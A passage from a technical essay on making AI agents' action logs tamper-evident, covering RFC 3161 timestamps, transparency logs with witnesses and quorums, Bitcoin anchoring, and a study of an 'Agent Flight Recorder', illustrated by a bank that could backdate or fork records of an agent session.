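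Neither bound helps much against a company that misstates when it learned of an incident. A company that found out on 1 March can wait until 6 March, write that it has just found out, and get a genuine timestamp for that statement.

### The gap between two stamps

Let A(k) and A(k+1) be the times of two successive stamps on the same chain, and take an entry that the second stamp covers and the first does not. Let c be the time when somebody really created the entry, and d the date written in it. Because the second stamp covers the entry,

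c ≤ A(k+1).

An honest harness would have included any entry dated before A(k) in the first stamped head. The verifier can therefore reject an entry that is missing from that head but has an earlier date, which leaves

d ≥ A(k).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

c − d ≤ A(k+1) − A(k).

A forger can therefore backdate the entry by at most the gap between the stamps. If the first token is in the chain just before the entry, and the verifier also rejects entries dated after the stamp that covers them, the forger can postdate it by at most the same gap. In practice, the verifier has to add to this limit the accuracies of the two tokens and a few seconds for a hash to reach the authority.

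With stamps every hour on the hour, an approval given at 16:30 first comes under the 17:00 stamp. The bank can backdate it to 16:00, but not to 14:05:47. But if the supervisor notices the missing approval at 14:40, the bank still has 20 minutes to rebuild the log since 14:00 with an approval in the right place, and the 15:00 stamp will then cover the forged version. An entry's exposure window is the time before its hash is safely outside the operator's control. Operators have to weigh the length of this window against the cost of anchoring more often.

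Timestamp tokens limit backdating only if the verifier compares the dates in the entries with the times in the tokens. An authority asked in 2026 to stamp a session dated 1 January 2020 would issue a valid token with a 2026 date. A program that checked only the hashes and the signature would accept the record.

### A stamp only at the opening

Sahir added RFC 3161 timestamps to Sasana to stop sessions like the one dated 2020. When a session opens, Sasana writes the first entry and sends its hash to an outside authority. It then adds the returned timestamp token to that entry and recomputes the entry's hash. All later entries chain from the new hash, so nobody can swap the token without breaking the chain. In a live run on 18 June 2026, FreeTSA, a free public authority in Germany, returned a 4,633-byte token. The design timestamps only the session's opening.

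The token shows that the opening entry existed no later than the time it records, and that every entry chained after it was made no earlier. A session opened with that token therefore cannot contain chained entries from May. However, no outside evidence shows that the second entry existed in June, or at any time before a verifier received it. Sahir writes that reconstructing the log for a different time would require forging the authority's signature, but this is true only of the opening entry.

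If the bank had used this design on 10 March, then in January it could have kept the opening entry and its token, discarded the rest, and written a new request, approval, update and result with March times. Every hash would have matched, and the token would have been genuine.

To invent a session that never took place, the bank would have to prepare a little in advance. It could run a small program that opens a session every hour, gets a token for it and saves both. If it later needed a session from a particular afternoon, it could take the opening from the right hour and fill in the rest. A year of hourly tokens comes to 8,760, which would take up about 41 megabytes if each were the size of Sahir's.

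Sahir discloses two other choices that weaken the design. If Sasana can't reach the authority, the session continues without a token and the checking program marks the timestamp check as skipped, so an operator can avoid the timestamp by blocking the connection. The program also checks the hash in the token but not the authority's signature, so it would accept a forged token. Sahir shows how to run the full check with OpenSSL, a cryptography program.

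### Stamping heads regularly and at the close

The harness can supply the missing bound by sending the newest chain head to the authority at fixed intervals, writing each token into the chain as the next entry, and having the head stamped once more after the closing entry. For an eight-minute session, stamps at the start and end may be enough. An agent that runs for three weeks needs the regular stamps, because without them its operator would have three weeks to rewrite the record.

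Haber and Stornetta suggested a related routine in which a company adds the hash of each document to a daily log and has the log stamped at the end of the business day. A single stamp would cover all the bank's sessions for the day, and a verifier could see whether any had since disappeared. A shared log would also make a stock of empty openings easy to spot, since it would list hundreds of sessions that opened and never closed.

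They recommend stamping everything routinely because companies seldom know at first which documents will turn out to be incriminating, or what changes would help. By the time a company knows, theDOCUMENT is already stamped. This argument works well for agent records, since many disputes will start weeks after the run. It is weaker when somebody notices the problem within the same interval, as the supervisor did at 14:40.

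The operator can also keep two chains for the same afternoon, one with an approval and one without, have both stamped every hour, and later produce whichever one it needs. The tokens don't name the requester, and RFC 3161 doesn't require the authority to publish a list of what it signed, so a verifier may never learn of the second chain. The operator must prepare both versions before it knows how the dispute will go, but it can easily predict questions about an approval.

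### Random beacons

Any public value that nobody could have predicted can provide a no-earlier-than bound. In Haber and Stornetta's linked certificates, the hashes that earlier clients submitted provide this bound. A random beacon is a service that supplies such values by publishing a new random number at set times, perhaps every minute, and keeping the old ones available. If the harness writes the beacon's 14:00 value into an entry, the entry cannot have existed in that form before 14:00.

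A beacon alone does not protect against backdating. In January the bank can look up the value for 14:00 on 10 March and copy it into a forged record. A photograph of a hostage holding a newspaper has the same weakness. It shows that the hostage was alive on or after the newspaper's date, but the photographer could have used an old newspaper.

Beacons are more useful against postdating. A vendor may have to show that it repeated a safety test after repairing a fault on 1 June. If the record must contain a beacon value from after the repair, the vendor can't submit the chain from a May test. It could still copy the text of the May test into a new chain that starts with a June value. To prevent this, the test itself must use the value, for instance as a reference number in a request to an outside system that keeps its own log.

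Haber and Stornetta make the same point with telephone calls. If a switch needs linking information from the previous call before it can connect the next, and passes on new linking information afterwards, timestamping becomes part of the call and sets an earliest and a latest possible time for it.

A beacon has one advantage over a token because many people see the same value, so the bound doesn't rest on one authority's key. But someone who learned the values before publication could still prepare entries early.

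### Wrong clocks, stolen keys and expired certificates

If the authority's clock is a day slow, every token it issues is dated a day too early but still passes all the cryptographic checks. RFC 3161 requires a trustworthy source of time but sets no overall security requirements for running an authority.

A stolen key does more damage, because the thief can sign tokens with any date, including dates before the theft. Adams and colleagues therefore warn that nobody can trust any token signed with that key, even one the authority issued honestly years earlier. They mention that genuine tokens can still be told from forged ones if the authority kept an audit trail of every token it issued, or if the client has a second token from another authority. The bank can arrange the second itself by sending each chain head to two authorities, so a forger would need both keys.

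When an authority retires a key, the tokens it already signed with that key remain valid as long as the revocation notice gives a harmless reason, such as replacement by a newer key. If the notice gives no reason, verifiers have to treat every token under that key as invalid. The bank can't control what the authority puts in the notice, which is another reason to use two authorities.

Timestamps can also protect signatures made with other people's keys. Suppose the supervisor signs approvals with a card, loses it in June, and the bank revokes its certificate. A thief could use the card to sign an approval dated March, so a verifier can no longer rely on just the signature and the date written on the approval. Adams and colleagues recommend timestamping a signature within minutes or hours of signing. The verifier then checks that the timestamp falls within the certificate's validity period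 and before its revocation. A real approval signed and timestamped in March passes this check, but the thief can't get a timestamp from before June.

### Renewing old timestamps

An authority's signing key and the hash function it relies on are secure for only a limited time. Haber and Stornetta point out that a broken hash function does more harm to timestamps than to payments. A transfer made before the break remains valid, but every earlier timestamp becomes doubtful because a forger may now be able to create a new record that matches an old hash.

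A timestamp can remain reliable after its cryptography is broken if the record and its old token are stamped again while that cryptography is still sound. Suppose a bank gets a token in 2026 and renews it with a stronger method in 2032, and somebody breaks the old method in 2035. The second stamp shows that the first token already existed in 2032, when nobody could have forged it, so a verifier can still rely on the 2026 date. A renewal in 2036 would be too late, because by then the "2026" token might be a forgery.

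*Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, 2007), published by the IETF as RFC 4998, defines a standard format for timestamp evidence. One timestamp can cover a group of records, because a tree structure combines their hashes into a single hash. When a timestamp is renewed, the new one covers both the original data and the earlier timestamps.

Bouncy Castle's *Class ERSEvidenceRecord*, the documentation for part of a cryptography library, distinguishes two kinds of renewal. Timestamp renewal, which stamps the old timestamp again, is enough if the authority's key is near the end of its life. If the hash function is weakening, the bank needs hash-tree renewal. It has to hash the original entries again with a new function, so it must have kept them and not only their hashes. Many agent logs will never need renewal if operators delete them after the AI Act's minimum of six months, but a bank that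 keeps loan records for decades should plan for it.

### Roughtime

*Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) describes a protocol that sets computer clocks and can produce evidence against a server that gives the wrong time. The draft was awaiting publication as an experimental document in March 2026.

The client picks at least three servers. It sends the first a random number, and the server signs a reply that depends on this number and states the time with a margin of error. The client hashes the whole reply together with a new random number and sends the result to the second server. The second server's reply must have come later than the first because it depends on it. The client does the same with each remaining server, then queries them all again in the same order.

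For any earlier reply i and later reply j, the client checks that

M(i) − R(i) ≤ M(j) + R(j),

where M is the stated time and R the margin. Suppose the first server reports 14:05:00 and the second 09:00:00, each with a margin of three seconds. The first reply puts the time at 14:04:57 or later, while the second puts it at 09:00:03 or earlier, although the second came afterwards. At least one of the servers must be wrong, and anyone with copies of the messages can confirm it.

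The second round is meant to detect servers whose clocks are fast. If the third server reports 19:00, it passes the first round because the last reply should have the latest time. The contradiction appears in the second round, when the first server reports 14:05.

The proof doesn't identify the faulty server, although the other servers' replies usually suggest which it is. Ladd and Dansarie leave it to others to maintain lists of trusted servers and judge the reports. The method misses errors smaller than the margins, and it fails if all the servers give the same wrong time.

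The bank could borrow Roughtime's method, although Roughtime is not a service for dating documents. The harness would alternate between two timestamp authorities and write each token into the chain before requesting a timestamp for the next head. This would prove that each token was issued after the previous one. If a token's stated time were earlier than the previous token's by more than the two authorities' accuracies allow, at least one authority's clock must have been wrong.

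This would also make collusion harder. If one authority agreed in January to sign a token dated March, the bank would still need March tokens from the other authority for the heads that follow, and the first authority could not supply them.

### Legal weight in the EU

Under the European Union's eIDAS Regulation, a court may not reject a timestamp as evidence solely because it is electronic or lacks the regulation's "qualified" status. If a timestamp is qualified, the court also presumes that its date and time are accurate and that the data have not changed, so a party that disputes the date has to produce evidence against it. To qualify, a timestamp must bind the time to the data so that changes are detectable, use an accurate time source linked to UTC, and bear the signature or seal of a qualified trust service provider, or an equivalent.

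*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* (2025) adds some of the security requirements that RFC 3161 leaves out. It names two European standards for timestamping services and adapts them. Providers that follow them must generate and hold their signing keys in certified devices, scan for vulnerabilities every quarter and commission a penetration test every year. They must also support RFC 3161 requests over an encrypted web connection. A provider may use other practices if it demonstrates that they meet the eIDAS requirements. Tokens that an authority declares to be qualified must contain a statement to that effect, which helps a verifier recognise them.

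The legal presumption applies to the time in the token. If the bank invents a record in January and gets a qualified timestamp for it, the court will presume that the record existed in January, but not that it existed on 10 March or that the supervisor ever pressed the button.

A 2024 amendment added a second kind of evidence, the qualified electronic ledger. According to Better Regulation's *Article 45k Legal effects of electronic ledgers* (2024), courts presume the integrity of the records in such a ledger and their "unique and accurate sequential chronological ordering". The article does not mention the records' clock times. Better Regulation's *Article 45l Requirements for qualified electronic ledgers* (2024) requires qualified providers to create and manage the ledger, which must establish where each record came from, keep the records in order and make any later change immediately detectable.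 *eIDAS* reproduces the Commission's detailed rules of December 2025, which require providers to secure the order with lists or trees of hashes. The annex itself adds no rule about the source of time.

If the bank's harness entered the approval and the database update in a qualified ledger as each happened, the presumption would help show which came first. The bank would also need timestamps to show that they happened on 10 March. If the bank entered both in January, with the approval first, the court would still correctly presume that the ledger recorded the approval first, but this would not show that the approval happened first.

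## Transparency logs and the witnesses that check them

An RFC 3161 timestamp authority does not have to publish the hashes it signs, so the bank could get timestamps for two versions of the same afternoon and later produce whichever it needed. A transparency log puts the hashes on an append-only list that outsiders can read. Its operator can prove that an entry is on the list and that nobody has changed or removed an earlier one. After adding entries, the operator signs a checkpoint, a short summary that fixes the contents of the whole list at its current length.

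The standard design comes from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for web certificates. Suppose the bank runs such a log, and the harness adds each session's final chain head as one entry. The agent completes eight sessions on 10 March and changes customer 4471's credit limit in session 3.

### A tree of eight entries

In a hash chain, each hash covers the one before it. In a Merkle tree, each hash covers two hashes below it, and a single root hash at the top covers everything. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency* (RFC 6962), give one rule for the entries at the bottom, called leaves, and one for the nodes above them:

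L(i) = H(0x00 ‖ entry(i))

N = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

The sign ‖ means joining the pieces end to end, and 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes. Without these two bytes, someone could join L3 and L4 and pass the result off as an entry, because its hash would equal that of the node above them. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, RFC 9162) keeps both rules but lets each log choose its hash function from an approved list, where the older document requires SHA-256.

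The bank's eight sessions give this tree:

```
                        R8
              /                    \
          N1234                    N5678
         /      \                 /      \
      N12        N34           N56        N78
     /   \      /   \         /   \      /   \
    L1    L2   L3    L4      L5    L6   L7    L8
```

If the number of entries is not a power of two, the left side holds the largest power of two smaller than the total, so a tree of six entries has four on the left and two on the right.

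Suppose the auditor holds a checkpoint with the root R8 and wants to know whether session 3 is in the log. The bank sends the entry and three hashes, L4, N12 and N5678. The auditor's program then works upwards:

1. It hashes the entry to get L3.
2. It combines L3 with L4 to get N34.
3. It combines N12 with N34 to get N1234.
4. It combines N1234 with N5678 and compares the result with R8.

If they match, the entry is in the log at position 3. This is an inclusion proof. The bank can't make one for a changed entry, because it would have to find different data with the same hash. The auditor also learns nothing about the other seven sessions except a few hashes.

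Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. With a hash chain, an auditor who holds only the newest head needs every later link to check an old entry. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) reported that proving a randomly chosen event was in a log of 80 million events might take 800 megabytes with a hash chain, but took three kilobytes with their tree.

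### Proving that the log has only grown

An inclusion proof covers only one checkpoint, so the auditor also needs to know that the bank did not rewrite anything between one checkpoint and the next.

Suppose the auditor received a checkpoint when the log had six entries. Its root was

R6 = H(0x01 ‖ N1234 ‖ N56).

Later the auditor receives the checkpoint for eight entries and asks the bank for a consistency proof, which consists of N1234, N56 and N78. The auditor combines N1234 with N56 and checks that the result is R6. The auditor then combines N56 with N78 to get N5678, combines N1234 with N5678, and checks that the result is R8. Both roots are computed from the same N1234 and N56, so the first six entries are identical in both versions of the log.

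If the bank had changed session 3 in the meantime, L3, N34 and N1234 would all be different. The old N1234 would produce R6 but not the new root, and the new N1234 would produce only the new root. The proof contains only one value for N1234, so the bank can't pass both checks.

The consistency proof also exposes truncation, which a bare hash chain does not. An auditor who holds R8 knows the log had eight entries and will reject a later checkpoint with six. For a log of about a million entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes. Once the proof passes, the auditor can keep only the newer checkpoint.

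Crosby and Wallach adapted the much older Merkle tree to audit logs, and Laurie and colleagues describe the tree in RFC 6962 as essentially the same, except in how it handles incomplete trees. Crosby and Wallach's assumptions also suit the bank's case better than those of Schneier and Kelsey, who trust the logging machine until an attacker takes it over. Crosby and Wallach assume that whoever runs the log may cheat from the first entry, but they need at least one honest auditor who keeps asking for proofs.

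Speed should not be an obstacle, since their prototype added 1,750 events per second on a single processor core, far more than most agents are likely to produce. They also describe how an operator can delete old events and prove that it removed only those an agreed rule allowed. A bank that must erase customer data could use that method, or it could log only hashes and delete the originals.

### What a log proves about time

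A log fixes the order in which entries are added to it. If the approval is entry 40 and the database update is entry 41, the operator cannot swap them after an outsider has the checkpoint. Their positions don't show when either entry was added, or how old the approval was by then.

A log may also contain dates, and how far a verifier can rely on them depends on where they are in the log and whose clock supplied them. In RFC 9162, each entry's leaf includes the time the log accepted the entry, so changing that time later changes the root. The log also signs a date with each root, and each date must be later than the previous one. Both dates come from the log's own clock, so if the bank runs the log, it can build the whole tree in January with March dates and satisfy every rule. RFC 9162 also allows entries to be slightly out of date order, so a verifier should not treat every small reversal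 as a forgery.

Newer logs often leave the date out. *Transparency Log Checkpoints*, from the Community Cryptography Specification Project (C2SP), requires three lines in a checkpoint: the log's name, the number of entries and the root hash. An operator could add a date on an optional extra line, but the specification advises against such lines, and the signature type it recommends doesn't cover them, so anyone could change the date without invalidating the signature. The second version of Rekor, a log for software signatures, no longer returns signed times, and Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* directs users to a separate timestamp authority.

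The reliable date is when somebody outside the bank received the checkpoint. If the auditor's server receives R8 at 19:00 on 10 March, all eight entries existed by then, whatever dates they contain. One checkpoint therefore gives the whole log the same no-later-than bound that a timestamp token provides.

The bank could also use a log that many companies share. To insert a March entry the following January, the log's operator would have to change a tree whose checkpoints the other companies already hold. Haber and Stornetta's linked certificates work similarly, but a verifier has to follow the links from client to client.

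### Two histories with valid signatures

All these proofs start from a checkpoint, and the bank decides which checkpoint each person gets. It can therefore keep two logs under the same name and key and show them to different people, which is called a split view.

Suppose the customer has spent €15,000 and disputes a fee for exceeding his limit. At the same time, the auditor is checking whether the supervisor approved the limit of €20,000 that the database contains. The bank prepares a history for each of them, here with made-up hashes:

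| | Auditor's copy | Customer's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Session 3 | Supervisor approves €20,000, agent sets €20,000 | Supervisor approves €8,000, agent sets €8,000 |
| Chain head in log entry 3 | 91ca | 2b7d |
| Number of entries | 8 | 8 |
| Root hash | 5e0f | c713 |
| Bank's signature on the checkpoint | Valid | Valid |

The auditor's and the customer's inclusion proofs both pass. Later consistency proofs will pass too, as long as the bank extends both histories and keeps them separate. The auditor and the customer have no particular reason to talk to each other, but if they compared checkpoints, they would find two different roots for a log of eight entries. Because the bank signed both, the two checkpoints together would prove that the bank cheated.

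The two Certificate Transparency standards treat this risk differently. In the 2013 standard, Laurie and colleagues wrote that Merkle trees avoid the need to trust logs blindly, because people can compare roots and detect a split view efficiently. In RFC 9162, Laurie and colleagues concede that a log can evade the audits by showing people inconsistent views, so it is "necessary to treat each log as a trusted third party". The mathematics is the same in both, but the 2013 standard assumed that people would compare roots, while RFC 9162 leaves the means of doing so to other documents.

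Crosby and Wallach proposed that everyone who receives a checkpoint should immediately pass it on to auditors, for example through a gossip protocol, in which computers keep forwarding what they have received. Not every auditor has to check every checkpoint, as long as someone checks each one. In the bank's case, its customers' software would contact auditors the customers don't know. Crosby and Wallach also suggested publishing each checkpoint somewhere that everyone sees.

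### What a witness checks and signs

Witnesses make the comparison before anyone relies on a checkpoint. A witness is an independent party that checks that the log has only grown, then adds its own signature, called a cosignature, to the checkpoint. The auditor and the customer then reject any checkpoint that lacks enough cosignatures, without having to contact each other.

C2SP's *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* sets out the exchange. For each log, the witness needs to store only the latest checkpoint it has signed. Suppose that is the bank's checkpoint for six entries. The bank sends the new checkpoint for eight entries, the old size and the consistency proof. The witness then does the following:

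1. It checks the bank's signature on the new checkpoint against a public key it already has.
2. It checks that the old size in the request, six, matches its stored checkpoint.
3. It verifies the consistency proof from R6 to R8.
4. It stores the new checkpoint, and only then returns its cosignature.

If the bank now submits the customer's version, which also has eight entries but a different root, the witness refuses to sign. It may keep the request, since a checkpoint with the bank's valid signature and a failed proof could be evidence of cheating.

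The witness must compare and store checkpoints in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if two requests arrive together, one for seven entries and one for eight, the witness could sign the larger checkpoint but end up storing the smaller one. The bank could then get it to sign a checkpoint with a different eighth entry.

Like a timestamp authority, a witness receives only hashes and can't tell a true entry from an invented one. When a log is new to a witness, it also has no earlier state to compare against. The old size is zero and the proof is empty, so the witness signs whatever history the bank presents. If the bank builds a log in January with entries dated the previous March, honest witnesses will sign it. The forgery can be detected only from their cosignatures, which are dated January.

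### The time in a cosignature

Each cosignature includes a time. C2SP's *Transparency Log Cosignatures* defines a cosignature as a statement that, at that time, the largest consistent tree the witness had seen for the log had the cosigned root. The time is part of the signed message, so nobody can change it without the witness's key. One variant of the format allows a time of zero, but the witness protocol forbids witnesses from omitting the time.

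A cosignature therefore also works as a timestamp for every entry in the log. Two consecutive checkpoints narrow down when an entry joined. If the witness signed R6 at 17:00 and R8 at 19:00, session 7 joined the log between those times. An early design document from Sigsum, an open-source transparency log project, describes using timestamps this way to prove that logging happened within an interval. As with two successive timestamp tokens, the gap between the checkpoints limits how far the bank can backdate an entry.

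A verifier with several cosignatures can also allow for a wrong clock. Suppose six witnesses sign a checkpoint, with five recording a time of about 19:00 and one recording 09:00. If the verifier assumes that at most one witness is wrong or dishonest, at least one of the two earliest times must be right, so it can safely conclude that the checkpoint existed by the second-earliest time. More generally, if up to f witnesses may be wrong, the verifier should use the time in position f + 1, counting from the earliest. Allowing for wrong clocks matters because neither C2SP specification sets a standard for the accuracy of a witness's clock.

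In a 2022 discussion on Sigsum's mailing list, one participant argued that a single cosignature mainly describes the state of the witness, while two from the same witness show that every entry in the smaller tree is still in the larger one. Verifiers of agent records will usually want both, because a single cosignature from January is consistent with a log that had been growing since the previous March and also with one fabricated that morning.

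C2SP recommends ML-DSA-44 signatures for new witnesses because quantum computers should not be able to forge them. A bank that keeps loan records for decades has reason to prefer these signatures, but it still needs to renew old evidence.

### How many witnesses are enough

A single witness could collude with the bank, and requiring every witness to sign would block the log whenever one was offline. Verifiers therefore usually apply a quorum rule, accepting a checkpoint if k out of n named witnesses have signed it.

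For a split view, the bank needs k signatures on the auditor's history and k on the customer's, which makes 2k in total. Only n witnesses exist, and each can sign a given history once. At least

2k − n

witnesses must therefore have signed both. An honest witness never does this, so the bank needs at least that many dishonest or compromised ones.

With n = 10 and k = 6, the two histories need 12 signatures from ten witnesses, so at least two must sign both. One dishonest witness is not enough, and the log keeps working if four are offline. Other choices of k trade one kind of safety for the other:

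| Signatures required out of 10 | Witnesses that must sign both histories | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

A quorum of five gives no protection, because the bank could send one history to five of the ten witnesses and the other history to the rest, and every witness would have followed the rules.

The small quorums in use today leave little margin for dishonest witnesses. A policy on Sigsum's mailing list for verifying GNU inetutils, a package of network programs, requires signatures from three of five witnesses. Two conflicting histories would need six signatures in total, so a single dishonest witness that signs both can complete a split view if the log's operator cooperates and the other witnesses' timing allows it. The same is true of a policy that requires two of three.

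The rule also depends on the auditor and the customer using the same list of witnesses. If their lists have no witness in common, the bank can show them entirely different trees even when every witness is honest. For agent records, the bank should therefore not be able to choose a separate list for each verifier. A regulator or an industry body could publish one list for everyone.

Witnesses must also be independent of each other. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes the project's first built-in policy for production use, which names three witnesses run by Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis. All three companies have the same parent. Rudberg calls this a weakness and expects later policies to add more independent witnesses. Until then, a verifier who worries about pressure on the parent company should perhaps count the three as one.

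The program that checks the signatures must also count correctly. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a flaw in sigstore-go, a library for verifying software signatures. Users could require entries from several logs, but the library counted multiple entries from the same log separately, so one compromised log could meet the requirement. Version 1.2.0 fixed the flaw. A quorum check would fail in the same way if it counted two keys from one witness as two witnesses.

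### Witness networks in 2025 and 2026

Working software for cosignatures is available today, but most of the services are trials. Valsorda (2025), in *Sunlight v0.5.0, and a recruitment drive*, announced an experimental witness as part of Sunlight, a program for running certificate logs. Geomys, the Sunlight developers' company, runs a staging witness, which is for trials before full service. Geomys warns in *The Navigli Staging Witness* that this witness is fairly likely to run into bugs and that a failure will not alert anyone on call.

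Google's TrustFabric team, which maintains widely used log software, also runs a development witness and a staging witness. It is still preparing its production witness, according to Transparency.dev. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists a testing witness and a staging witness. IPng's production witness is under construction and has no launch date. When Rekor's developers released its second version, they said they would add witnessing "soon".

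These labels matter for evidence because Google's team reserves the right to reset its development witness without notice. A witness that has lost its stored checkpoints treats the bank's log as new and will sign a different history from the start. The team intends not to reset its staging witness without a good reason, which is a stronger commitment but not a guarantee that a court could rely on.

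Capacity looks like less of a problem. IPng Networks tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests per second. A log's operator can apply to join shared lists at witness-network.org, which some witnesses load automatically. Sigsum has added support for this to its own software. A bank could therefore get its log onto several staging witnesses with little work.

The bank could also use existing logs instead of running its own. Sigsum's production policy covers two logs, run by Glasklar Teknik and Mullvad VPN, to which users submit signed hashes. The bank could sign each chain head, submit it there, and get back a proof with cosignatures that a verifier can check offline. These logs and their witnesses are already in production, but the two log operators share a parent company.

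### A log that nobody watches

Witnesses establish that everyone sees the same list, but they don't read it. Suspicious entries have to be noticed by someone else, called a monitor. Valsorda writes in *Building a Transparent Keyserver* that logs are "useless without monitoring", just as backups are useless if nobody ever restores them. Crosby and Wallach argue more formally that if an operator knows nobody will audit an entry, it can tamper with that entry unseen, so the log is by definition not tamper-evident.

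The Go programming language's log works well in this respect. It stores the hash of every published version of a Go software package, and Go's download tool checks new packages against it. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) explains that an attacker who releases a malicious version cannot hide its entry. The package's author knows which versions are genuine and can watch the log for others.

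In the bank's case, the supervisor knows which approvals she gave and the customer knows which limits he asked for, but neither can recognise an entry that consists only of a hash. The bank could also log two versions of session 3 and later produce the more convenient one, because nobody could tell that the two hashes on the public list belonged to the same session. The log solves the problem of duplicate chains only if each entry is labelled with its session and verifiers refuse records from any other log.

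Labels can reveal private information, however. Valsorda built a log of encryption keys for email addresses and did not want to publish the addresses, so he replaced each one with the output of a verifiable random function. This is a kind of hash that only the holder of a private key can compute but that anyone can check. The bank could label its entries by applying the same function to the customer number. Customer 4471 would ask the bank for his label once and could then search the log for every session that concerned him. Outsiders would see only that some customer had several sessions.

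A monitor can also miss entries if the log's operator gives it only old checkpoints, an attack described in Sigsum (2021). Suppose the log grows from checkpoint *a* to checkpoint *g*, but the operator gives the monitor nothing newer than *c*. The operator adds a false entry after *c* and uses *g* to prove its inclusion to a victim. The victim accepts the entry, and the monitor never receives it. Nobody can prove afterwards that the log or a witness misbehaved, because *c* and *g* are consistent and every signature was made honestly.

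The times in the cosignatures limit this attack. If the monitor accepts only a checkpoint that witnesses signed within the last day, for example, the operator can delay it by only about a day. The log must then get fresh signatures even when it has no new entries, and Valsorda's log does so every 24 hours. The first version of his monitoring tool lacked this check, and adding it took about 15 lines of code. C2SP's witness specification leaves open how monitors should get cosigned checkpoints when the log is uncooperative, and suggests that monitors may need more cosignatures than ordinary users do.

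A monitor who finds an unknown hash under customer 4471's label will ask the bank for the original entry, so the bank should save each entry before it logs the hash. If the bank loses an original, the loss looks exactly like a refusal to show a malicious entry, a danger Valsorda also warns of in his own design.

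## Public blockchains, anchoring intervals and the cost of backdating

A verifier who relies on a timestamp authority or a group of witnesses has to trust particular organisations. A public blockchain, which is a list of transactions grouped into blocks, spreads that trust across the thousands of independent computers that copy and check it. Bitcoin, the oldest, gains a new block about every ten minutes. If the bank puts a hash into a Bitcoin transaction, anyone can see that the hash existed by the time the block containing it was created.

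### From one entry to a Bitcoin block

Every Bitcoin transaction costs a fee, so a separate transaction for each entry would be wasteful. OpenTimestamps, an open-source project, combines many people's hashes into one transaction. According to OpenTimestamps' *A timestamping proof standard*, its calendar servers, which submit the transactions, are free and require no registration. Todd, in *opentimestamps announcement*, describes how the system works. For the bank, the steps would be:

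1. The harness sends its newest chain head to an aggregation server.
2. The server combines all the hashes that arrive within the same second into a Merkle tree and passes the root to a calendar server.
3. The calendar periodically combines the roots it has received into a larger tree and puts that tree's root into a Bitcoin transaction.
4. A miner, one of the computers that compete to add blocks, includes the transaction in a block. The block's 80-byte header contains the time and the root of a Merkle tree of all its transactions.

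The finished proof is a list of operations that each add bytes or compute a hash. The verifier starts from the chain head, repeats the operations and compares the result with the root in the block header. The verifier needs a copy of Bitcoin's headers but doesn't need access to the calendar. In one of Todd's examples, the proof for a file containing the text "Hello World!" leads to block 358,391, dated 28 May 2015.

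Until the transaction is in a block, the bank has only the calendar operator's promise to submit it. Once it is, the bank should download the complete proof so that it doesn't depend on the calendar being online when a dispute arises. The calendar cannot backdate a proof. Eternity Wall, a company that runs a calendar, acknowledges in *OpenTimestamps performances* (2017) that it could fake the time of a request but not the time at which the blockchain completed the proof.

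Each header also contains the hash of the header before it, and a miner has to make an enormous number of guesses to find a valid header. To replace a block from last March, a forger would have to redo this work for that block and every later one, and overtake the rest of the network while it kept adding new blocks.

### How precise a Bitcoin date is

Miners set the time in a block header, and Bitcoin's rules allow them some leeway. Todd estimates that the time is very likely accurate to within two or three hours and almost certainly to within a day. *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof for Transparency Services* (Fassbender, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, therefore treats the block's position in the chain as the proof and its clock time as a guide for human readers.

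The proof also takes a while to arrive. Fassbender writes that the calendars typically add hours before a hash reaches a block. He recommends then waiting for six confirmations, meaning the block itself and five more, because the network occasionally replaces its newest blocks with a competing set. The five extra blocks take about 50 minutes. The sample output in Auto Archiver's *OpenTimestamps Enricher* shows a calendar waiting for the same number of confirmations.

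The supervisor gave the late approval at 16:30, but its timestamp was 14:05:47, less than two and a half hours earlier. A Bitcoin block's timestamp could be wrong by that much, so Bitcoin alone can't settle this dispute. It would easily expose a backdated record that the bank wrote the following January.

Fassbender also allows operators to use RFC 3161 tokens alongside Bitcoin proofs. The token gives the time to the second, and the Bitcoin proof can rule out forgery with a key stolen later. If someone steals the authority's key in June, for example, they cannot have forged a token anchored in a Bitcoin block in March. Fassbender notes that a Bitcoin proof lacks the legal presumption that some jurisdictions attach to qualified timestamps.

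Fassbender, who runs the anchoring service Umarise, discloses that the verifier he publishes for checking proofs gets its block headers from a single website. Under his own rules, it should report "unverifiable", because it relies on that website instead of the blockchain.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues built and tested an anchored record designed for agents. Each event has fields for the action the model proposed, the policy check, the human approval, what actually ran, its effects, the sources the agent had read, the software versions, and any other agent that delegated the task. The recorder links events in a hash chain and, after every 100, builds a Merkle tree with root M(t). It then computes

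R(t) = H(M(t) ‖ R(t−1))

and sends R(t) to a contract, a small program on a blockchain. The contract stores this root with the batch number, a pointer to the previous root, the sender's address and the block's time. If a whole batch is missing, the pointers no longer match.

The researchers compared five configurations, each adding one layer to the one before. They edited, deleted and reordered events at ten positions in a 10,000-event log, including the last two. They also created forks, second histories that branch off from the original.

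| Configuration | Edits and deletions caught | Reordering caught | Forks caught | Median time per event (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.3 |
| Structured events | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.0 |
| With hash chain | 90% | 100% | 0% | 48.2 |
| With Merkle batches | 100% | 100% | 0% | 48.8 |
| With blockchain anchoring | 100% | 100% | 100% | 47.6 |

There were no false alarms. On its own, the chain missed edits and deletions only at the final event, because no later entry contains that event's hash.

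The 90% figure evidently applies to a forger who changes an event but not the later hashes. An operator who recomputed those hashes would evade detection by the chain at all ten positions, and could also rebuild the Merkle batches if it held the only copies. The fork test is closer to the bank's case, since both histories are internally valid. A different history has a different root, which can't match the one already on the blockchain, so the test's result follows from the design and mainly confirms that the software works as intended.

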